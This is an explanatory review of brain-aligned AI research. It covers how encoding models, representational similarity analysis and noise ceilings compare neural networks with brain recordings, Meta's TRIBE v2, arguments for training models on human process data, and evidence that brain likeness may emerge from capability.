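# Brain-aligned AI: does matching human minds and brains make AI systems better, and should humans be the standard?

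## What it means for an AI system to be brain-aligned

Brain-aligned AI is a loose name for work that compares artificial neural networks with human or animal brains and, in its more ambitious forms, tries to make the networks more like the brains. In a typical study, a scanner records a person's brain activity while they watch a film or read a story one word at a time. A researcher then runs the same film or story through an AI model and records the numbers its internal units produce. The model counts as brain-aligned to the extent that those numbers predict the brain data, or that inputs producing similar brain activity also produce similar activity in the model. The degree of alignment always depends on the brain region, the stimuli and the method of comparison.

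Some researchers expect more brain-like networks to handle unfamiliar situations better, fail in ways people can foresee, and be safer. Others think models become more brain-like on their own as they become more capable, doubt that the usual scores measure brain likeness, or see no reason to treat the human mind as the standard. Judging these positions requires some knowledge of what data researchers record, what they compute from it, and how they use the results.

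In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of what people want or ought to want. Brain alignment is similarity between a system's internal activity and a brain's, and by itself it implies nothing about goals. Any two people's brains are far more alike than a brain and a computer program, yet two people can want opposite things. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, treats value alignment as a separate goal that is notoriously hard to define and measure. Developers mostly pursue value alignment by shaping outputs, for instance by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The survey raises the possibility that human-like internal structure would make this easier, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

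### What can match, and what a match is for

Behaviour is the easiest thing to compare. It includes the labels a system gives to images, the words it predicts and the mistakes it makes. Mistakes are the most useful to compare because two systems that each get 90% of a test right may get entirely different questions wrong.

Internal representations are the patterns of activity that an input produces inside a system before it gives an answer. Two systems can behave the same way but have different representations, so matching behaviour doesn't prove that their representations match. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate this with quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that sort the same list into the same order by different procedures. Different behaviour supports a safer inference, that either the systems' representations differ or the step that turns representations into output does.

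Cognitive dynamics are the order and timing of the steps in a thought, and how much effort each step takes. A language model and a human reader might finish a sentence in much the same internal state, even though the model processed it in one even pass and the reader stumbled on an ambiguous word and went back. Comparing only their end states would miss this difference.

Researchers use a match at any of these levels in four ways, and people often cite evidence for one use in support of another. The first use is measurement, which leaves the AI model unchanged and for which a poor match is as informative as a good one. When the match is a training target, developers adjust the model's internal weights until its activity or judgements come closer to the human data. Brain data can also guide architecture, as when an engineer keeps a design change because it makes a network fit the brain better,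 but never trains the network on the brain data. The last use is evaluation, which differs from measurement in that someone has decided that a higher score is better. A high measured match in an ordinary model supports the idea that ordinary training produces some brain likeness, but it does not show that increasing the match would make the model better.

### What brain recordings capture

Nobody can read out a living human brain neuron by neuron, so every comparison rests on a partial and noisy record.

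Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that follow it. The scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels, 2 to 3 millimetres on a side, each of which pools the activity of a great many neurons. According to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a whole-brain image takes 1 to 4 seconds. The blood response peaks about 5 or 6 seconds after the stimulus. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in the scanner for 45 minutes. They saw a new word every half-second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covered four words and no fMRI measurement corresponded to a single word.

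Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, while magnetoencephalography (MEG), which costs more, records the magnetic field just outside the skull. Both track brain activity at the scale of milliseconds, but they locate it poorly because signals from many regions blend before they reach the sensors. MEG's spatial resolution is several centimetres. Toneva and Wehbe used this fine timing to separate stages in reading a single word. Activity related to the number of letters appeared over visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after the word was shown, and activity related to its part of speech appeared towards the left front of the head at around 200 milliseconds.

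Microelectrodes, fine wires that surgeons place in brain tissue, record the electrical spikes of single neurons or small clusters of them. No other method matches their combined detail in space and time. But they reach few sites, and a neuron's response to the same picture varies between showings. Because they require surgery, most of this work is done on animals, chiefly macaque monkeys. fMRI covers the whole brain at once, with tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels. Vision researchers can study monkeys, but Oota and colleagues point out that language research can hardly use animals and depends mainly on scanners and scalp sensors.

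### Encoding models

The commonest comparison is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a model's internal activity. (A decoding model runs the other way and recovers the stimulus from the brain.)

A researcher shows a person *n* stimuli and records how strongly one voxel responds to each, which gives a list *y* of *n* numbers. The same stimuli go through the AI model. The researcher picks one of its layers and notes the activity of that layer's *p* units for each stimulus, which gives a table *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns. With fMRI the two must also line up in time, so Toneva and Wehbe predicted each brain image from the words shown during the four images before it. The researcher then sets aside part of the data, often a fifth, and uses the rest to find the list of weights *w* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

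‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α‖*w*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is a penalty on large weights, and it turns ordinary regression into ridge regression. The penalty is needed because *p* is often much larger than *n*. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), for example, describes a regression with roughly 78,000 features per stimulus. With that many free weights and no penalty, a regression can reproduce its training data perfectly, noise included, and then fail on anything new. With the penalty there is a single best answer:

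*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

Here *I* is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose α by cross-validation, testing several values on parts of the training data left out when fitting the regression.

Finally, the researcher applies *w* to the stimuli set aside at the start and computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) follows the usual procedure of averaging the correlations over all voxels in a region, then over people, to report one brain score per model and region. Only *w* is learned, while the AI model stays fixed. Fitting *w* can amplify some of the model's units and ignore others, which is one source of the disputes over what a high score means.

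Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Toneva and Wehbe, for example, did not report correlations. They reported how often they could use the predictions to identify which of two stretches of text a person had been reading. Each stretch spanned 20 brain images, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Raw correlations between predicted and measured brain responses tend to look low. In recordings of six people watching the television series *Friends*, *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) reports values up to about 0.5 in visual cortex, the best-predicted part of the brain in the study. The correlations fall short of 1 partly because the model is imperfect and partly because the recordings are noisy. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly accurate model cannot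 account for measurement error. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise, by checking how closely the brain's responses match when the same stimulus is repeated.

Suppose a model scores 0.30 in a region whose noise ceiling is 0.50. Dividing one by the other gives 0.60, so the model reaches 60% of what is attainable. To see where a ceiling like 0.50 might come from, let the true signal in a voxel have variance *S*² = 1 and the noise on a single showing have variance *N*² = 3. If the researcher averages over *k* showings, the ceiling is

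√(*S*² / (*S*² + *N*²/*k*))

With one showing, the ceiling is √(1/4), or 0.50. With three showings, the noise variance falls to 1 and the ceiling rises to about 0.71. The same model would then score about 0.42 instead of 0.30, a 40% increase in the raw score, but would still reach 0.60 of the ceiling. Papers that report explained variance square both the score and the ceiling, so they would give the same model 0.09 out of 0.25, or 36%. The 0.60 and the 36% are both correct, but a reader who compares them directly will draw the wrong conclusion.

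Corrected scores can be very high. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports encoding models for single electrodes in macaque visual cortex that reach noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 in area V4 and 0.88 in the inferior temporal cortex. The standard deviation for V4 is 0.30, which suggests that some individual values exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation. This can happen because the noise ceiling used for the correction is also an estimate.

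### Representational similarity analysis

An encoding model has to learn a mapping from model units to voxels. Nobody knows in advance which unit of a network should correspond to which voxel, or which voxel in one person to which electrode in a monkey. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing only which stimuli produce similar patterns of activity in each system, which doesn't require matching individual units.

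The method computes how different the patterns of brain activity are for each pair of stimuli in a set. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. The results fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with zeros on the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself. The researcher builds a second table in the same way from the AI model's activity and correlates the two tables, counting each pair once.

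Take three pictures: a dog, a wolf and a car.

| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank | Model dissimilarity | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| wolf–car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

The dog and the wolf are the most similar pair in both the brain and the model, but the animal further from the car is different in each. The ranks of the three pairs therefore differ by 0, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5.

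That 0.5 is very weak evidence, because three pairs can be ranked in only six orders, and a random ranking would score 0.5 or higher half the time. Real studies use far more stimuli, and the number of pairs grows quickly. One widely used data set has 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that it is safer to compare only the order of distances, because fMRI may distort the neural geometry and a linear relation between model and fMRI distances can't be assumed. When some models predict ties, they recommend a different rank measure, Kendall's tau-a, which is the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree. For the three pictures, it is 0.33. The choice of statistic can change how models rank, even on the same data. In one of their simulations, Spearman's measure ranked two crude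 category models above the true model that had generated the data, while Kendall's did not.

Nili and colleagues also estimate upper and lower bounds for the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, which gives a slightly high estimate because the average includes that person. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. Researchers need a better model if their best one falls below this range, and better data if it reaches the range but the range is far below 1.

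Representational similarity analysis let researchers compare data that could not otherwise be compared directly. In an early application, which Muttenthaler and colleagues describe, Kriegeskorte's group showed the same pictures to monkeys with implanted electrodes and to people in an fMRI scanner, and found that the inferior temporal cortex of both species grouped the pictures in similar ways. Later work used the method to link timing from MEG with locations from fMRI. It gives less detail than an encoding model, because it produces one summary for a whole region, while an encoding model predicts every voxel and so yields a map of the brain.

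### From monkey neurons to a public benchmark

The modern line of work dates from *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), which compared many image-recognition networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the visual pathway for recognising objects. The networks that categorised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better. In a network that matched people on a range of recognition tasks, the top layer predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex and the middle layers predicted responses in V4, an earlier stage, although the network was not trained on neural data.

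Toneva and Wehbe extended the comparison to language and then used it to study changes to the model. In the language model BERT, they switched off the learned attention in one layer at a time, so that the layer weighed all the words in its input equally. Doing this in any of the first six of BERT's twelve layers unexpectedly improved the prediction of brain activity, for passages of up to 25 words. They then gave the altered versions 13 tests of grammar, and reported significantly better results than the original on 8 of them and parity on 4 more. Altering layer 11, which had harmed the brain prediction, mostly gave equal or worse results on grammar. Brain recordings served here as a guide to the model's architecture, and BERT was never trained on them. However, the 8 out of 13 combines the results of several altered models. The version with layer 6 changed had the top score on four of the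 eight tests, and the versions with layer 1 and layer 2 changed had the top score on two each. The layer 6 version did worse than the original on some of the other tests.

Martin Schrimpf, then a doctoral student at MIT, began Brain-Score in 2017 as an open platform where anyone can submit a model for comparison with brain recordings and human choices. *Brain-Score*, the paper that introduced the platform, described the scoring system as "far from complete" and proposed regular updates with new brain data. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) later argued in the journal *Neuron* that single experiments constrain a model too little, so the field should combine results from many laboratories into suites of tests that one model has to pass together. By 2025 the platform held nearly a hundred data sets and researchers had tested thousands of models on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models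 Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*. It now covers language as well as vision, and MIT's *Brain-Score* page lists several papers from 2026 that draw on it.

### TRIBE v2: predicting the brain without changing the AI

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts a person's fMRI response to almost any video, sound or text. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a "digital twin of human neural activity" that lets neuroscientists test ideas without scanning someone each time. It models brain responses and is not the kind of brain-trained AI that some researchers hope will generalise better, though the two are easy to confuse.

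d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works. Three existing AI models process the input: Llama 3.2 for text, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 for sound and V-JEPA 2 for video. A further network, a transformer with eight layers, combines their internal activity over windows of 100 seconds, and a final layer converts the result into predicted responses at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 voxels below it. To allow for the slow blood response, the developers shifted the brain data by 5 seconds. They trained on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested mainly on another 695, which brings the total to more than 1,100 hours.

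TRIBE v2 predicts brain responses well. On the cleanest test set, its output had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median participant's own recording. That result reflects the noise in one person's scan as well as the quality of the model. TRIBE v2 also reproduced some classic laboratory findings it hadn't been trained on. When given flashed pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted extra activity in the regions that neuroscientists associate with each.

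But the developers froze Llama and the other two models before training began. The errors in predicting the scans were used to adjust only the layers on top, so the three models did not change and got no better at grammar or at recognising objects. TRIBE v2 is an encoding model, though nonlinear and much larger than a ridge regression, and its success is evidence about how much brain-relevant information ordinary AI models already contain. To improve an AI model with brain data, developers would have to use those errors to adjust the model itself, then test it on something other than predicting brains. d'Ascoli and colleagues also acknowledge that their fMRI-based model cannot follow events at the scale of milliseconds and treats the brain as a passive observer that never acts, so it reveals little about cognitive dynamics.

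A model can predict brain responses well without sharing the brain's organisation. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) ran standard mapping experiments on TRIBE v2 after checking the method on artificial data containing known maps. In a human brain, each side of the early visual cortex responds to the opposite half of the visual field. Strawa found no such effect in TRIBE v2's predictions (a standardised difference of 0.05, against 2.73 in the artificial data) and no map of direction in the visual field. d'Ascoli and colleagues had expected some damage of this kind because they averaged the video model's activity over the whole frame to keep the data manageable. The map of sound frequency in auditory cortex was also missing, with preferred frequencies spread over only 0.14 of an octave. This is harder to explain because nothing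 in the audio path averages over frequency in the same way. Strawa suggests that the training sound, which was mostly speech and film, may be responsible.

TRIBE v2 placed responses to motion in the right part of the brain. Of the 1% of cortical points most selective for moving dots, 22% lay in MT+, a small motion area that covers 0.42% of the cortex. When Strawa removed the video's silent audio track, the share dropped to 10.7%, which is still far above chance, but it is odd for a visual signal to depend on audio. Strawa considers TRIBE v2 a usable stand-in in experiments on what kind of thing a person is looking at, but not in experiments on where it appears in the visual field or on the pitch of a tone.

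## The case for using human minds and brains as training targets

TRIBE v2 leaves the AI models it is built on unchanged. Other researchers want to use human data to change the models themselves, and Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make the most developed case for this in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They use the term for abilities that shape intelligent behaviour but barely show up in the data developers use to train and test AI. Examples are noticing that a plan is failing, switching strategy, thinking up a new explanation and judging what someone else feels, all of which psychologists know well. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity, and Mineault and colleagues infer these abilities from the fact that people could not get by without them.

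The argument has three premises. The first is that AI models learn mostly from records of what people did, and that these records omit most of the thinking behind it. A published proof, for example, leaves out the week its author spent on a failed approach and her decision to drop it. The second is that models learn an ability unreliably when the records contain little evidence of it. The third is that data about the thinking itself would supply what is missing.

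The premise about records is the safest of these, though people do write down some of their thinking and developers already train models on it. Mineault and colleagues cite this as support for their case. Process supervision, which rewards a model for correct intermediate steps as well as for the right answer, can improve mathematical reasoning, but for most tasks nobody knows what the correct intermediate steps are.

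### Jagged intelligence as a sign of missing data

The evidence for the second premise is that AI systems perform well on some tasks but fail surprisingly on others that people find easier, a pattern called jagged intelligence. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term to a 2024 message by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, observes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI.

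Mineault and colleagues use chess puzzles to illustrate the problem. They asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to write a web application with three puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move, and ran the request ten times. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but none completed the task reliably, most often because the puzzles were illegal positions. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn to move. The program had imported a chess library that could have caught the error. When the researchers gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept using the same failing approach. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would check that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues attribute these errors to a failure of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

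This example is a single request made to models from late 2025, and the paper acknowledges that the fault may be gone by the time people read about it. Newer evidence of unevenness comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

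A shortage of reliable grading could also explain those results. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Mineault and colleagues would agree that abilities advance fastest where measurement is easy. But if the problem is grading, developers could fix it with better graders and would not need recordings of human thought.

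Ordinary development may also reduce the unevenness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a jaggedness index. They measure how many human standard deviations a model scores from the human average on each task, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the results across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, and the index fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues present this as a worked example, and two tasks cannot establish a trend. Still, Mineault and colleagues concede that conventional research may remove the jaggedness before neuroscience has much effect, though they say the data would still be useful for studying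 human intelligence.

### Three kinds of process data

Mineault and colleagues propose collecting three kinds of data. The first is variables inferred from cognitive models. A cognitive model describes mathematically how people perform a task, including quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how many moves ahead a chess player looks. Researchers fit the model to many people's choices to estimate these quantities, then generate artificial examples that include them. An AI model trains on the examples, which can only be as good as the psychological theory used to generate them. The precedent is problem-solving, which Newell and Simon described as a search through a tree of possibilities. Mineault and colleagues regard the reasoning traces now used to train language models as the product of such searches, and they want equivalents for planning, complex decisions and reasoning about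 other minds.

Process-tracing data come from observing people while they do a task. Eye-tracking and mouse-tracking show which options a person considers, and in think-aloud studies people describe each step as they take it. Mineault and colleagues also include odd-one-out tasks, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. With enough of these choices, researchers can tell which images people treat as alike.

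Paired neural and behavioural data combine a record of what people do during a task with recordings of their brain activity. Several groups have reported gains from training audio and video models on brain activity. Mineault and colleagues make the narrower claim that recordings would be most valuable for the abilities that behaviour reveals least.

Mineault and colleagues would keep today's architectures and training methods and change only the training signal, so the AI system need not be built like a brain. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* sets out an older argument for learning from neuroscience, that engineers should borrow the brain's design. For instance, animals learn from far less data than AI systems do, partly because their genes encode useful wiring, and neurons save energy by firing rarely. Earlier still, researchers wrote cognitive processes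 into programs by hand, in systems such as SOAR and ACT-R.

### What large brain datasets cover

Mineault and colleagues surveyed 21 intensive neuroimaging datasets to find out whether suitable recordings exist. They sorted the tasks in each dataset by a published scheme with three levels of AI ability. The top level contains abilities that AI has largely mastered, such as visual perception and language comprehension. The middle level includes planning and working memory, and the bottom level contains abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as cognitive flexibility, empathy and lifelong learning. The large datasets mostly covered vision and language.

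Neuroscientists do study the other abilities. Mineault and colleagues also classified about 12,000 preprints from 2025 and an existing database of imaging studies. They found many studies on the lower two levels, but these were typically small, short experiments designed around one hypothesis. A language model sorted the papers, so the exact proportions are less reliable than the overall pattern. The paper reports a similar gap in the benchmarks that AI companies publish.

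AI does well in the areas that neuroscientists have recorded at scale. This match is suggestive, but brain data did not produce it. AI models became good at vision and language by training on enormous numbers of images and texts. The survey therefore shows which recordings are missing, but not how much they would help.

Mineault and colleagues propose about 500 hours of well-labelled recordings as a first milestone. They base the figure on datasets that many neuroscientists have reused, such as the Natural Scenes Dataset, and acknowledge that nobody has the scaling laws needed to predict how much brain data would improve an AI model. Five hundred hours is a modest amount, since TRIBE v2 alone trained on nearly as much. The tasks would be new, and should draw heavily on the missing abilities. Mineault and colleagues suggest games such as chess and Diplomacy, because people will play them for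 long periods. They call it "an empirical question" whether training on such data instils the abilities, and want to use the 500 hours to test this before anyone pays for more.

### The survival-curve argument

Mineault and colleagues also argue quantitatively that humans and AI models fail differently on long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, the model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. With a higher *p*, the same decline still happens, but over longer tasks. People can notice a mistake and recover, so their success rate should fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

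The data come from METR, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% horizon, *t*₅₀, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and an 80% horizon, *t*₈₀. Mineault and colleagues use these horizons to draw curves of the form

*S*(*t*) = 0.8^((*t*/*t*₈₀)^*k*)

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*. Every curve passes through 80% at *t*₈₀, and *k* sets its shape. With *k* = 1 the failure rate is constant, as in the *pⁿ* example. With a smaller *k*, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. For current models *k* is about 0.68. On a task ten times as long as *t*₈₀, the exponent is 10^0.68, or about 4.8, and 0.8 to that power is 0.34.

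| | *k* | Success at *t*₈₀ | Success at 10 × *t*₈₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Current AI models | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Humans | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The March 2026 version of the paper put AI models in the top row, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, but Ord had given up that view a month earlier. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who found *k* below 1 for every model. Hamilton's values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, which agree well with the revised curves. Larger models failed less overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its *k*.

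The human curve is fitted to two data points, a 50% success rate at about 90 minutes and a 20% rate at 16 hours. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two such points, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape. If the true rate at 16 hours were 10%, *k* would be 0.51 and success at ten times *t*₈₀ would be 0.49; if it were 30%, *k* would be 0.23 and success would be 0.68. This rate is uncertain because the people were contractors, and METR has said that their incentives to succeed were weak.

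The value for AI models has a different weakness. Mineault and colleagues derived that value from the average ratio of *t*₈₀ to *t*₅₀ (0.19), but METR reads both horizons off one S-shaped logistic curve, so the ratio depends only on the curve's slope. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. Hamilton found that METR's type of curve fits about as well as the one Mineault and colleagues use. Logistic curves through the same numbers give 0.37 for AI models and 0.51 for humans at ten times *t*₈₀, which shrinks the gap from 26 percentage points to 14.

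Lining the curves up at *t*₈₀ also hides who does better on a given task. In the paper's figures, the human *t*₈₀ is about 4 minutes, so the human entry of 0.60 is for a task of roughly 40 minutes. A typical model with a *t*₅₀ of 5 hours has a *t*₈₀ of 57 minutes, so its entry of 0.34 is for a task of nine and a half hours. At that length the human curve has dropped to 0.26, below the model's. A LessWrong analysis, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares METR's fitted curves directly and puts GPT-5 behind the contractors only on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly matched the contractors at every length. But if well-motivated people did twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5 would lead only on tasks shorter than about 36 minutes.

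Even a real difference in *k* need not come from better error correction. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Mixing tasks a model can always do with tasks it can never do flattens the curve, even if the model corrects no mistakes. Mixing contractors with and without the right expertise has the same effect. Task length also measures difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

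The curves support the modest claim that, relative to each group's own *t*₈₀, AI success has fallen faster with task length than the contractors' did. They do not show that metacognition is the cause or that process data would fix the problem. Meanwhile, developers have lengthened the tasks that models can finish by making failure rarer throughout. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

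### Matching brain activity or matching reasoning

Mineault and colleagues want both psychological and neural data. Others choose between them, partly because they want the match for different purposes.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for training AI on brain recordings. Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, he treats a person's observable actions as a projection of their brain activity. Perfect recordings would in principle let someone reconstruct everything the person wrote, along with much that they never expressed. Real recordings only approximate brain activity, but Donoso hypothesises that they still contain useful information that actions lack. This doesn't follow from the claim about perfect recordings, because a scanner that blurs several seconds of activity together may lose the information that the written text left out.

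Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, would use scarce brain data for a few valuable training steps. Signals of reward and confidence, some of which arise without the person intending to report anything, could supplement the ratings that developers now use to teach models human preferences. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which reflects the rule a person is following and the alternatives they are considering, could supplement written examples of reasoning. His paper is theoretical, and he rates the existing research on training models with such prefrontal signals as "very low". He concedes that recordings are noisy, expensive and different for each person, and that inferring a mental process from an active brain region isn't straightforward.

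Mariya Toneva, whose work with Wehbe used brain recordings to guide changes to BERT, also proposes using them to make AI models more informative for neuroscience. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes that neuroscientists treat AI models as they treat mice or fruit flies, as complex systems that they did not design but can experiment on. When a model resembles the brain too little to be informative, researchers can brain-tune it, which means training it further to predict brain recordings. Toneva favours recordings of people listening to audiobooks or watching films, because these activities combine perception, language, memory and prediction. It is unclear whether they would exercise the abilities that most interest Mineault and colleagues, such as noticing that one's own plan is failing, which listeners and viewers never have to do.

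Toneva aims to understand the brain, and a brain-tuned model could help with that even if it were no better as an AI system. She describes the evidence that brain-tuning makes language models more brain-like as still emerging. She adds that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides, and that researchers are still working out how to map AI models onto brains so that comparisons are meaningful.

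Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for matching human reasoning at the cognitive level, meaning the considerations a person weighs and the rules for combining them, rather than at the neural level. Many existing systems learn people's preferences by fitting a linear score to their choices, but in interviews many people described rules with thresholds. A doctor allocating kidneys might first exclude any patient unlikely to survive the operation and then compare waiting times. A linear score could reproduce most of her decisions, but it would allow a long enough wait to outweigh a poor chance of survival. Even if the system's network activity resembled brain activity, the doctor could not tell from that which rule it used.

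Their main reason for wanting this match is trust, whereas Mineault and colleagues hope for broader abilities. They asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three equally accurate AIs: one that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person, one that accurately explains reasoning foreign to humans, and one that cannot explain itself. About 87% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like AI, but this is a weak test of preference. When asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority preferred it in only five, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. The survey measured what people say about imaginary systems, and the human-like one had the most flattering description.

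Keswani and colleagues call the survey a proof of concept and say it needs repeating outside the United States. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes an AI's explanations easier to understand. Existing models of human decisions often fail in new settings, and people misreport their own reasoning. Nobody knows how closely an AI would have to match someone's reasoning to earn their trust.

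The games that Mineault and colleagues recommend would let researchers directly compare which data improve AI most. Researchers could record people's moves, spoken reasoning and brain activity in the same game, then measure how much adding the reasoning or brain data improves on training with the moves alone.

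## The case that brain likeness comes with capability

Some researchers think networks develop brain-like representations by getting good at recognising objects or predicting text. The object-recognition networks of Yamins and colleagues, for example, predicted the responses of monkey neurons without any training on neural data. If this view is right, brain likeness is a by-product of capability and developers don't have to seek it, which weakens the case for collecting brain data to improve AI.

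### Why different learners might converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are like two shadows of the same object, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text could develop similar models of it.

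Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this convergence. First, hard goals rule out most solutions: many representations are good enough to tell day from night, but far fewer also support recognising faces and judging distances. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to settle on simple fits to the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. It would counter the fact that larger networks have more ways to fit the same data, which might otherwise make them less alike. Brains face many of the same tasks, so the argument would apply to them too.

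For one idealised kind of learner, Huh and colleagues derive what the shared representation would be. The learner practises telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its best, it assigns two observations *a* and *b* the similarity

log [ *P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*) ] + a constant

where *P*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs and *P*(*a* | *b*) is how often it occurs near *b*. If forks turn up in 2% of all moments but in 40% of moments near a plate, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these ratios would be the same for pictures and sentences, and both learners would arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't meet that condition. No photograph conveys a belief in free speech, and Huh and colleagues accept that two models can converge only as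 far as their inputs carry the same information.

Their evidence comes from comparing which items each model places closest together. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more visual tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models, given Wikipedia captions, also agreed more with vision models given the matching pictures. However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is far from a single shared representation, though probably well above chance, since two unrelated models with 10 neighbours each among 1,000 items would overlap by about 0.01.

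Some of the reported convergence is a product of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with a network's width even when the two networks have nothing in common. Depth can also raise scores, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling which inputs were paired, and corrected for it. After the correction, convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall similarity, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that convergence is limited to neighbourhoods. It reports convergence in global structure too, but finds that this weakens substantially when the measure is stricter about distances.

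### Six hundred models and four people

Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly. In *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2026) spell out the prediction that if brains share the common representation, whatever brings models closer to each other should also bring them closer to brains.

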